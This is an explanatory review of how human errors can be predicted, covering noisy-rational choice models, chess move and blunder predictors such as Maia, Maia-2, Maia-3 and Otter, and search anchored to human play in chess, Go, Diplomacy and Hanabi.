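# Predicting the mistakes of imperfect agents: when a goal is not enough and the agent's reasoning must be modelled

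## Why knowing an agent's goal does not predict its mistakes

Goal-based prediction means forecasting what an agent will do by working out which action best serves its goal. It works well for competent agents. If a strong chess player can force checkmate in three moves, an onlooker who finds the mate can predict the next move with near certainty, without knowing how the player thinks. The method breaks down with a beginner, who wants to win just as much but may well miss the mate and play one of perhaps thirty other legal moves. Knowing that the beginner wants to win gives the onlooker little help in predicting which one.

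Many wrong moves are still predictable. A beginner who checks only what a move wins immediately will take the same poisoned pawn every time an opponent offers it. A mistake that recurs in the same circumstances is a systematic error, as opposed to random noise. Such errors are typical of bounded agents, which have limited time, memory, knowledge or computing power and include every human being. Psychologists, engineers, economists and computer scientists have all built predictors of these errors, where a predictor is any person, theory or machine that assigns probabilities to what an agent will do next. Their attempts all raise the question of what a predictor needs to know besides the agent's goal, and whether it must model the agent's reasoning to find that out.

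### Assuming the agent is rational

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained goal-based prediction with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The computer's program is too complicated for the person to follow, so the person works out the most rational move, given the rules, the goal and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the design stance, in which one predicts a machine by following its program. He acknowledged that the intentional stance assumes the machine's design is optimal, so its predictions fail wherever the design has a weakness. They also fail when the person predicting is too weak a player to find the best move.

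Dennett thought that when a goal-based prediction fails, people first revise what they suppose the agent knows or wants. They might decide, for example, that a chess player didn't see the bishop. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) disagreed. He imagines a neighbourhood boy at a lemonade stand who gives change that is two cents short. People would first assume that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents. Stich grants that people look for hidden beliefs or motives when a mistake is bizarre, but says they don't need to when it is familiar. The boy wants to give the right change and knows what the coins are worth, but he makes an error in getting from there to his action.

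Stich's point is about explaining a mistake, but predicting one requires more information. Knowing that the boy is bad at sums gives us reason to expect the wrong change. We would have to know how he subtracts to predict that he will be short by exactly two cents.

### Adding noise to the goal

The standard repair keeps the goal and adds chance. In a noisy-rational model, better actions are more likely but any action is possible. The usual formula is

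P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b))

where V(a) is the value of action a for the agent's goal and the sum runs over every available action b. Since the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, people often write the rule as P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a)). The number β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely; as β grows without limit, the agent always takes the best one. At β = 10, an action worth 0.1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

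*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to the psychologists Thurstone and Luce and to perception experiments in their field. Experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder, and people erred often when the difference was small but seldom when it was large. Economists replaced brightness with expected payoff, so that mistakes that lose a little payoff are more common than mistakes that lose a lot. In machine learning the same rule is called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as the most common model of noisy choice in both machine learning and AI alignment.

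The formula has a limit that no choice of β removes. Divide the probability of one action by that of another and the denominators cancel:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β · [V(a) − V(b)])

If a is the better action and β is zero or more, the exponent is zero or more, so the ratio is at least one. A worse action can therefore be as likely as a better one, when β = 0, but never more likely. A negative β reverses the whole ranking, which describes an agent that is trying to fail.

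Changing the formula does not help as long as probability still rises with value. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models chess players to catch cheats, found that the exponential rule fits chess poorly. The model he used from 2011 to 2019 makes the probability of each inferior move a power of the best move's probability: pᵢ = p₁ raised to exp((δᵢ/s)^c), where δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best. The parameters s and c describe the player's skill, and Regan and Haworth call them sensitivity and consistency in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. The exponent is never below one, so again no move can be more probable than the best. In economics, the requirement that better options be more probable is an explicit axiom, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey call monotonicity in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). They regard a violation as a weak form of anti-rationality.

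They also show how noise could break the axiom. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3 on average, and the agent's estimate of the first is very noisy while its estimates of the other two are nearly exact. The worst option will then sometimes look best, while the middle option almost never will, so the agent will pick the worst more often than the middle. But Goeree and his co-authors cite a proof by Haile and colleagues that a model of this kind can fit any pattern of choices if the noise is tailored to each option. To predict a mistake this way, a modeller must first specify which action the agent will misjudge, which is what the model was supposed to predict.

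### A worked example

In an invented chess position, a player can choose among three moves, and the value of each is the true chance of winning after it. Most players choose move C, which captures a piece but loses to a reply that is easy to overlook.

| Move | True value | Share of players | Best fit using true values (β = 0) | Value seen one move ahead | Fit using seen values (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
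| A | 0.60 | 30% | 33.3% | 0.62 | 30.1% |
| B | 0.55 | 15% | 33.3% | 0.55 | 15.0% |
| C | 0.20 | 55% | 33.3% | 0.68 | 54.9% |

Cross-entropy is the usual score for comparing predictors. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A predictor whose probabilities matched the exact shares in the table would score about 0.97 nats, and none can do better on average.

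Given the true values, the noisy-rational formula does best at β = 0, where it gives each move a probability of one third and scores about 1.10 nats, the same as a guess made with no knowledge of chess. The players' choices are worth 0.37 on average and a random choice is worth 0.45, so any positive β pushes the predicted average above 0.45, further from the truth. No rule that gives better moves at least as much probability as worse ones can beat one third each on these shares. A negative β of about −2.3 improves the score to 1.01, but it describes players who want to lose, and it still gives B a higher probability than A.

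If the players look only one move ahead, they see the piece that C wins but miss the reply, so C looks like the best move, at 0.68. With the values they see and β = 10, the same formula predicts shares that match the observed ones almost exactly. The goal is still to win, so all of the improvement came from modelling what the players see.

The match is weak evidence for looking one move ahead, because the seen values in the table were made up to produce it. Three freely chosen numbers per position can reproduce any shares, which is the same problem as with tailored noise. Looking one move ahead becomes a real predictor only if the rule fixes the seen values before anyone knows what the players did, and if it also works in other positions.

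### How often real people break the ordering

In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik captured on d4 with a knight and lost to a reply several moves later that he had not seen. Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) follows the chess program Stockfish through the same position at increasing search depth, which is roughly the number of moves by either side that the program looks ahead. The capture looked good from depth 9 to depth 14, but at depth 15 Stockfish found the refutation. Regan and his student Tamal Biswas then measured the depth at which the program exposes players' errors across a large set of tournament games. That depth rose steadily with the players' rating, from near zero for novices to a little over 10 for the best. A program's search depth is only a rough stand-in for how far a person looked, but the pattern is consistent with players choosing moves by what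 they can see.

In Regan's phrase, weaker players "are more likely to be diverted by shiny objects". The alternative, that they prefer weaker moves, fits his data badly. Regan's *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) looks at novices in 6,082 positions that each offered at least ten moves of nearly equal value. The novices played the best move 17.8% of the time, the second best 13.2% and the third best 10.0%. On average, then, even novices favour better moves, and a goal-plus-noise model describes their overall play rather well. It goes wrong in positions that contain a trap. When Regan added the chess program's shallow evaluations to his model, its rate of correct predictions across all the positions with ten or more nearly equal moves, with or without a trap, rose from 17.8% to 20.0% for novices and from 30.9% to 34.6% for elite players. These gains are modest, but according to the University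 at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), lecture notes on the model, the new version ranks an inferior move as the most likely one 10 to 20% of the time, which the old version could never do. The notes call the claim that the best move is always the most likely "empirically false".

The failure was much larger in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022), which tried to predict the next action of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The players' goal was plain and known, but the noisy-rational model was no more accurate than random guessing in any of the three kitchens tested.

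Laidlaw and Dragan argue that the formula treats each departure from the best action as independent of the others, while people depart from it consistently. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The formula still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan kept the formula but applied it to whole policies, a policy being a rule that assigns action probabilities to every situation. Their model starts by treating good policies as more likely than bad ones, and each observed action shifts the odds towards policies that fit it. Within a game of under three minutes, this model predicted people nearly as well as one trained on records of human play. Predicting systematic errors therefore doesn't always require an account of the reasoning behind them, because a predictor can also learn them by observing the agent. Before the first observation,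 though, it has only the goal to base its predictions on.

Adjusting β to the person is a weaker remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tried it on simulated people with built-in biases, running the formula backwards to infer their goals from their behaviour. Fitting β helped, but it could not always capture the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) ran a similar test with short-sighted simulated people. Treating their errors as random noise led to very poor inferences about what they wanted. Assuming the right type of error, even at the wrong strength, gave much better inferences in many cases. Knowing what kind of mistake a person makes seems to matter more than knowing how often they make it.

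### Three ways to predict an error

The simplest of three broad approaches to predicting mistakes is goal plus noise, which assumes that the agent pursues its goal with some random error. It needs only a goal, a value for each action and a single number, β, that sets how random the agent's choices are, and it carries over easily to new situations. However, it always gives a better action a higher probability than a worse one, so it can't predict when an agent will favour the worse action.

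A process model predicts behaviour by running through the steps the agent is thought to take. A model of a player who looks one move ahead is a very simple example. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger model, in which the agent plans a limited number of steps, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. In a maze where each key opens only one door, this agent can use up a key too early and lock itself out of the room it was heading for. Process modelling applies Dennett's design stance to people, so the modeller has to know or guess the steps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a model assembled from a list of known biases will go wrong wherever the list has a gap. It recommends deriving the errors from a principle instead, by treating people as resource-rational, which means that they make the best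 use of limited computation, given the time and effort thinking takes.

A learned behaviour model is a statistical model, usually a neural network, fitted to records of what people did. One example is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained on millions of online chess games. Such a model needs a great deal of data and may not transfer to situations unlike those in the records. Its builders do not specify the steps by which it reaches a prediction. In chess, it might rely on surface features of the position that tend to go with a certain blunder, or it might have learned to work through the position much as the player does.

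That last possibility is why AI safety researchers care about predicting mistakes. Developers train language models to predict what people write, including their errors. If predicting an error requires running the reasoning that led to it, training a model to predict accurately may produce a planner inside it, which is a component that searches for actions that serve some goal, even though nobody intended to build one. If surface cues are enough, accurately predicting human mistakes is not evidence that the model contains a planner.

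## Chess: predicting the moves and blunders of players at each rating

Chess players leave an unusually complete record of their decisions. By 2020 people had played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free website whose public archive stores every move and the time each player had left. Each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, so researchers can compare people of nearly equal skill. On the Elo scale, someone rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Lichess uses a system derived from Elo, and in 2020 its average rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Because chess programs have outplayed every human since about 2005, a program can grade each move far more reliably than the person who made it.

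These records allow a direct test of the idea that weak players play like strong ones who look less far ahead. Chess websites already rely on this idea when they give beginners a beatable opponent, usually by limiting the depth of a strong program's tree search so that it examines fewer moves ahead. Such a program may lose about as often as a beginner does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg asked whether it also makes the same moves.

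### Weakened engines and the first Maia

"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and kept only games between two players in the same band. It drew 10,000 test games from each band. It dropped the first five moves by each side, which players have often memorized, and all moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions per band remained. It scored each model by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is the move the human played.

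Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. That was the highest rate among eight versions, ranging from very weak to superhuman, taken from different points in its training.

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it was trained on human games to predict the next human move instead of finding the best one. There are nine Maia networks, each trained on 12 million games from a different rating band. Each network takes the current position and the last six moves by each side, and returns a probability for every legal move. It does not search ahead, because adding a tree search made its predictions less accurate.

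| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, a weak version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, a very strong version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

At every search depth, Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version was the best predictor, although it plays far better than they do. These results count against the idea that weak players are strong players who search less, since shallow Stockfish would then predict weak players better than it predicts strong ones, and better than deep Stockfish does. Depth 1 also predicted moves better than depth 5, which is hard to explain if greater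 depth corresponds to greater human skill. CSSLab, the University of Toronto lab behind Maia, describes the weakened program's play as regular Stockfish chess "with a lot of noise mixed in".

The weak half-trained versions of Leela matched beginners' moves more often than experts' moves, but still only about a quarter of the time. A network early in its training plays badly, but most of its moves differ from those a human beginner would make.

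This is evidence against the idea that weak players search broadly to a fixed depth and judge the resulting positions as Stockfish would. People look at a few lines, some of them deeply, and misjudge what they find. Shallow search could still be part of the explanation, since shallow evaluations improved Regan's model.

Each Maia was most accurate at or slightly above its own band and less accurate further away on either side. Maia 1100, for example, predicted 1100-rated players much better than 1900-rated ones. There must therefore be many positions in which the most common move among weak players differs from the most common move among strong ones. If weak players usually found the good move and otherwise blundered at random, the good move would be the best guess at every rating, and every model would predict stronger players better because they blunder less. CSSLab calls the weaker players'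 tendencies an "1100-rated style". Some of the differences may be matters of taste between equally good moves, and the styles overlap heavily, since Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions.

Every model tended to be less accurate at predicting worse moves, although the Maia networks were almost always more accurate than Leela, even on blunders. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia's top prediction was that exact move more than 25% of the time, according to CSSLab. A random guess among thirty legal moves would be right about 3% of the time, and the top prediction of a goal-plus-noise model with correct values would never be such a mistake.

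### Predicting whether a player will blunder

Predicting whether a player will make a mistake may be simpler than predicting which move the player will choose. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these positions, and a table of the solutions, called a tablebase, gives the result of every move under perfect play. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by leading tournament players.

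The best predictor involved no psychology at all. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is q = b/n, the chance that a random move is a blunder. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

blunder rate = q / (c − (c − 1)q)

This formula fitted the general shape of the data quite well, with c at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. It predicts that amateurs will blunder 6% of the time and tournament players 1% in a position where half the moves are blunders. The predicted rates rise to 38% and 8% when nine moves in ten are blunders. The formula is the simplest kind of goal-plus-noise model, with two grades of move and one number for skill. It does well because it only has to predict how often people blunder, not which blunders they make.

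Anderson and colleagues then predicted whether individual moves were blunders, using a set in which half were, so guessing would score 50%. Blunder potential alone scored 73%, and adding similar counts for the opponent's replies raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone scored only 55% and the time left on the clock 53%, and neither improved a model that already had the difficulty features. Skill reduces blunders, but positions vary more in danger than players do in skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

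Rating was more useful for predicting blunders when the players compared had faced the same position. Across 25 positions with over 500 recorded blunders each, rating alone predicted who would blunder with 62% accuracy. In most of the common positions, stronger players blundered less, but in several the blunder rate stayed flat, and in several others it rose with rating. In the examples of rising rates, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. A model in which greater skill only reduces random error cannot produce a blunder rate that rises with rating. Presumably something stronger players have learned misleads them in these positions, but the study does not identify what.

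Chess players were worse than the model at spotting these blunders, even though they could imagine themselves in the player's place and the model used a simple count of bad moves. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and judged which one had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the model. The comparison favoured the model, because its count came from a tablebase, while the people had to work out for themselves which moves were bad.

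Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish's evaluations, which they converted into probabilities of winning based on the results of real games. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained neural networks to predict blunders, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and tested them on 9 million of each. With only the board as input, the best network was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's score for the position raised this to 71.7%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 56.4% of the time with the board alone and 63.0% with the added inputs.

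The network's predictions of blunders would be wrong more often in ordinary games, where far fewer than half of all moves are blunders. If 5% of moves were blunders and the network correctly classified 72% of blunders and 72% of other moves, only about one in eight of the blunders it predicted would happen.

Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a network predicted whether more than 10% of the players had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time on another balanced test. The researchers suggest that grouping the decisions reduces noise. The specialised networks were also far better at predicting blunders than the Maia move predictors. One likely reason is that a move predictor can estimate which moves are popular without learning which are bad.

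### Maia-2, Maia-3 and Otter

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, they could predict the right move at one rating level, a terrible mistake at the next, and the right move again at the level after that. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its accuracy in predicting players' moves, averaged over weaker, stronger and master-level players, was 53.25%, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia.

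Maia-2 also improved the probabilities, lowering perplexity from 4.67 for the best earlier Maia to 4.07. Perplexity, a restatement of cross-entropy, is the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Maia-2 tended to give the moves people played a higher probability than Maia 1900 did, and the difference was largest for errors and blunders. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that Maia-2 set to a low rating still encodes the chess concepts it fails to act on, so its weak play does not come from a lack of chess knowledge.

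Two models from 2026 show that earlier moves have more than a small effect on what people play next. Tang and colleagues had left these moves out because they thought the effect was small, and because in theory the current position contains everything that matters for the next move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer* (May 2026) and tested a small version of it with and without earlier positions. It scored 54.0% from the current position alone, 55.4% with the previous seven positions, and no higher with the previous 31.

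The gain was largest for weaker players. Earlier positions barely affect which move is best, so they would hardly help a predictor that works only from the player's goal. They help predict people's moves because they contain evidence about the player, such as what they are planning or tend to overlook. Laidlaw and Dragan's model of Overcooked players also improved when it used people's earlier actions.

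The full Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and does no search. It correctly predicted the player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from blitz games, which typically give each player three to eight minutes. On the same positions, the original Maia scored 51.6% and Maia-2 scored 52.0%. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 53.7% with the earlier moves as part of its input. The previous record was 55.9%, set by Allie, which uses search and is more than four times the size of Maia-3.

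At low and intermediate ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players are simple to model but inconsistent, which leaves little for a better network to learn, while strong players are consistent but harder to model. Consistent with this, making the network larger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. But some of the apparent randomness must be predictable, because earlier positions helped most at the low ratings, perhaps because a move that looks random in a single position may be typical of that player.

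*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), published in August, also added the clock. Its basic version, given only the position and the ratings, scored 47.6%. Adding the last 20 moves raised the score by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the time limit and the time remaining raised it another 2.38, to 55.23%. Both gains appeared in every rating band, so even beginners' moves depend on the clock.

Kumar S probably overstates the case in concluding that ignoring earlier moves is the main weakness of models given only the position. Otter's basic version scored well below Maia-2, which is also given only the position, so it had more room to improve. Maia-3's small version started at 54.0% and gained only 1.4 points from history. Otter's test also included openings, where players follow familiar sequences, and history and clock together added 12.6 points over the first five moves by each side.

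Earlier moves cannot replace the board position as input, though. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, built models that predict each move from the previous four without representing the position. The models were least accurate in the middle of the game, when players have left familiar sequences of moves.

Otter's 55.23% and Maia-3's 57.1% are not comparable because they come from different tests. Otter's test used rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and drew equal numbers of positions from 11 rating bands. Maia-3's test used blitz games and left out the first ten moves of each game and all moves after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds. The choice of test can change a model's score by more than a percentage point. Maia-2 scored 53.25% on its own test and 52.0% on Maia-3's.

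### What the top guess leaves out

Otter systematically underpredicts blunders. According to Kumar S, it favours sensible moves even when the player goes badly wrong, and all earlier models of human chess share the problem. Kumar S attributes this to blunders being rare and so carrying little weight in training. But even a model with perfect probabilities can miss blunders in this way, because move-matching accuracy depends only on the model's top guess.

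Suppose that in some position 50% of players make a safe move, 30% make the same blunder and 20% make another safe move. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things happen, gives the three moves 50%, 30% and 20%. Its top prediction is the first safe move, so its move-matching accuracy is 50%. A second model that gives the same moves 79%, 1% and 20% has the same top prediction and accuracy, even though it gives the blunder far too low a probability. The difference does show up in cross-entropy, which is 1.03 nats for the calibrated model and 1.82 for the second.

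Networks such as Otter learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a blunder less than its true probability, however rare the blunder is. Otter's probabilities for blunders may still be too low, but how often its top guess misses a blunder doesn't show whether they are. A better test would collect the positions in which the model gives blunders a combined probability of 30% and check whether players blundered in 30% of them. Maia's 25% on terrible mistakes also understates how much it can predict, because it counts only the mistakes that Maia ranked above every other move and leaves out any it ranked a close second.

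### Why an average of players can beat each of them

Relying on the top guess also makes each Maia play above the rating of the people it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the conditions for this. In their simplest setting, a perfectly trained model of many players gives each move the average of the probabilities that the individual players give it. If the model picks moves at random according to those probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' expected results, which cannot exceed that of the best player. Always playing the most probable move instead works like a majority vote. Suppose every player plays the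 best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that picks according to these probabilities also plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable move plays it every time.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on Lichess game records, leaving out all players above a certain rating. When the networks nearly always took their top choice, the one with a limit of 1000 played at about 1450 to 1500, and the one with a limit of 1300 reached about 1500. Neither surpassed its players when it picked moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities. With a limit of 1500, the network did not surpass its players even when it took its top choice, probably because the games in that set were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, the players' choices were more alike, which would leave fewer individual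 errors to cancel out.

Taking a model's top choice works like a vote among players. It removes the mistakes peculiar to individuals but increases the frequency of those that most players share. In the invented position from the previous section, most players make the same losing capture. A model that always plays its top choice would make that capture every time, and so do worse than the players do on average.

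A Maia that always plays its top choice therefore poorly represents any one player at its rating. Its extra strength is not evidence that it reasons better than the people it learned from, since averaging their choices could be enough to produce it. Picking moves at random from well-calibrated probabilities would reproduce the players' mistakes at the right rate, but a single game would mix the habits of many people.

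## Chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi: adding search to a model of human play

Maia picks its move in a single pass through a network, although people look ahead when they play chess. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a tree search of ten rollouts per move, each a simulated line of play, and Maia matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often. More rollouts made no further difference.

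Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added the same kind of search to the same Maia networks and predicted human moves better than the networks did alone. They note that the earlier test used a standard chess engine's search settings, which are chosen for winning games. Their settings kept the search close to moves that people commonly play.

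### How the search works

Both groups used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. The search needs a network with two outputs: a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and an estimate of who will win. Maia has both, and it learned both from human games. Each rollout then has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a line of play. At every position along the way it takes the move with the highest score, Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1).
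2. When the line reaches a position that the search has not examined before, the network estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
3. The search adds this estimate to the running average Q of every move on the line.

In the score, P is the move's prior, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. After the last rollout, the most-tried move is the prediction, and each move's predicted probability is its share of the tries, n/N.

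The exploration constant c sets how much weight the search gives the prior relative to the results of looking ahead. Suppose the network gives one move a prior of 0.9 and a second move 0.1. After 16 rollouts, the search has tried the first move nine times, with an average result of 0.10, and the second seven times, with an average of 0.30. At c = 0.5 their scores are 0.28 and 0.325, so the search tries the second move next. At c = 2 the scores are 0.82 and 0.40, so it tries the first. If the prior comes from human games, a large c therefore keeps the search close to the moves humans usually play.

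### Putting a price on unusual moves

An anchor policy is a model of typical human actions that a search procedure pays a penalty for departing from. Jacob and colleagues write the trade-off as an explicit objective, in a method they call piKL. It chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π, τ)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a and τ is the anchor policy. KL(π, τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number λ is the price of departing from the anchor. For fixed values, the solution is

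π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

An invented example with three moves shows the effect of λ.

| Move | Anchor | Value | Result at λ = 1 | Result at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At λ = 1, the search barely changes the human probabilities. When λ falls below about 0.29, the top prediction switches from A, the most common move, to B, the best move.

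If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the solution is the noisy-rational formula with β = 1/λ. An anchor learned from people removes that formula's main limitation, which is that a worse action can never be more likely than a better one. Move A has the lowest value of the three, yet it is still the most likely at λ = 1. The model's systematic errors come from the anchor, which has to learn them from records of play. Search only shifts probability towards moves that seem better, and a move with zero probability under the anchor still has zero probability after search.

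Monte Carlo tree search solves nearly the same problem. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that AlphaZero's visit shares track the solution of an objective with the two distributions in the opposite order, KL(τ, π) instead of KL(π, τ). This changes the solution to π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The order makes little difference in the example above, where this formula gives 0.38, 0.52 and 0.09 at λ = 0.2. Jacob and colleagues also found that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in practice.

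In tree search, λ rises in proportion to c and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts, so a longer search with the same c moves further from human habits. A value of c that works for 50 rollouts may be too small to keep play close to those habits over 5,000.

### Results in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per move with five values of c. In chess they used three of the Maia networks. In Go they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on later ones. The table gives move-matching accuracy in per cent.

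| Players predicted | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

At the best setting, search raised accuracy by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 points for the three groups of chess players and by 0.7 points for the Go professionals. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the gain for the weakest players is close to zero. With the weakest anchor, search lowered accuracy in every row, including by 3.7 points for 1100-rated players. The effect of search therefore depends on how well it is anchored, which largely explains why the two studies' results differ.

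Search also improved the probabilities as a whole. Cross-entropy can't score visit shares directly, because the penalty is infinite when the search never visits the move the human played. Jacob and colleagues instead used the smooth formula from Grill and colleagues. Cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 nats for 1900-rated chess players and from 1.388 to 1.359 for Go professionals.

The obvious explanation is that strong players plan more, so a model that plans predicts them better. The results for different time limits fit this. For 1900-rated players, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of nearly 0.6.

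Search may also improve the predictions simply because it improves the model's moves. Stronger players and players with more time make better moves, so search would bring the model closer to them even if they found those moves without searching. Search helped each Maia even more when it predicted players rated above the ones it had learned from, but both explanations predict that result.

Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. At c = 2, the setting that best predicted 1900-rated players, Maia 1900 with search scored 88% against the same network without it. Maia 1900 needed the extra strength because, without search, it plays worse than the people it imitates in all except very fast games, even when it sticks closely to its top choices. The weakest Maia, by contrast, plays better than the people it imitates because it averages out their individual mistakes. Jacob and colleagues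 did not test the version with search against people.

### Games that need cooperation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and a player is unlikely to win without help from others. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so ordinary tree search, which assumes that players take turns, does not apply. Jacob and colleagues studied no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their orders.

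For each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for every player from a network trained on human games, then simulates the turn hundreds of times. In each simulation, every player draws an action using the piKL formula and the average result each action has had so far against the other players' simulated choices. The final policy is the average over all the simulations.

With λ = 0.1, this program predicted human orders as well as the imitation network did, and it scored 21.1% in games against six copies of that network, where an equal share would be 14.3%. With λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with about 46% for search without an anchor, and its predictions of human orders were about 6% more accurate than those of unanchored search. The light anchor made the program stronger, probably by helping it predict its opponents' orders. Programs trained purely by reinforcement learning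 predicted people badly. One of them, DORA, had an accuracy of 29.1%. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

Hanabi is a fully cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A team can score up to 25 points. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation network on about 236,000 two-player games, then added anchored search. In the table, both partners use the same method and sample actions from its probabilities.

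| Method | Accuracy in predicting people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| Search, λ = 10 | about the same | 15.2 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search with no anchor | 25.3% | 20.2 |

The imitation network scored far below the players it predicted, who averaged 15.9 points in the training games. A team that makes three invalid plays gets nothing, so even slightly too many blunders can lower the average score a lot. Search at λ = 10 brought the score almost exactly to the human level without making the predictions less accurate. According to Jacob and colleagues, search mostly prevented disastrous mistakes, in situations where good and bad actions differ most in value, and otherwise kept to human signalling conventions.

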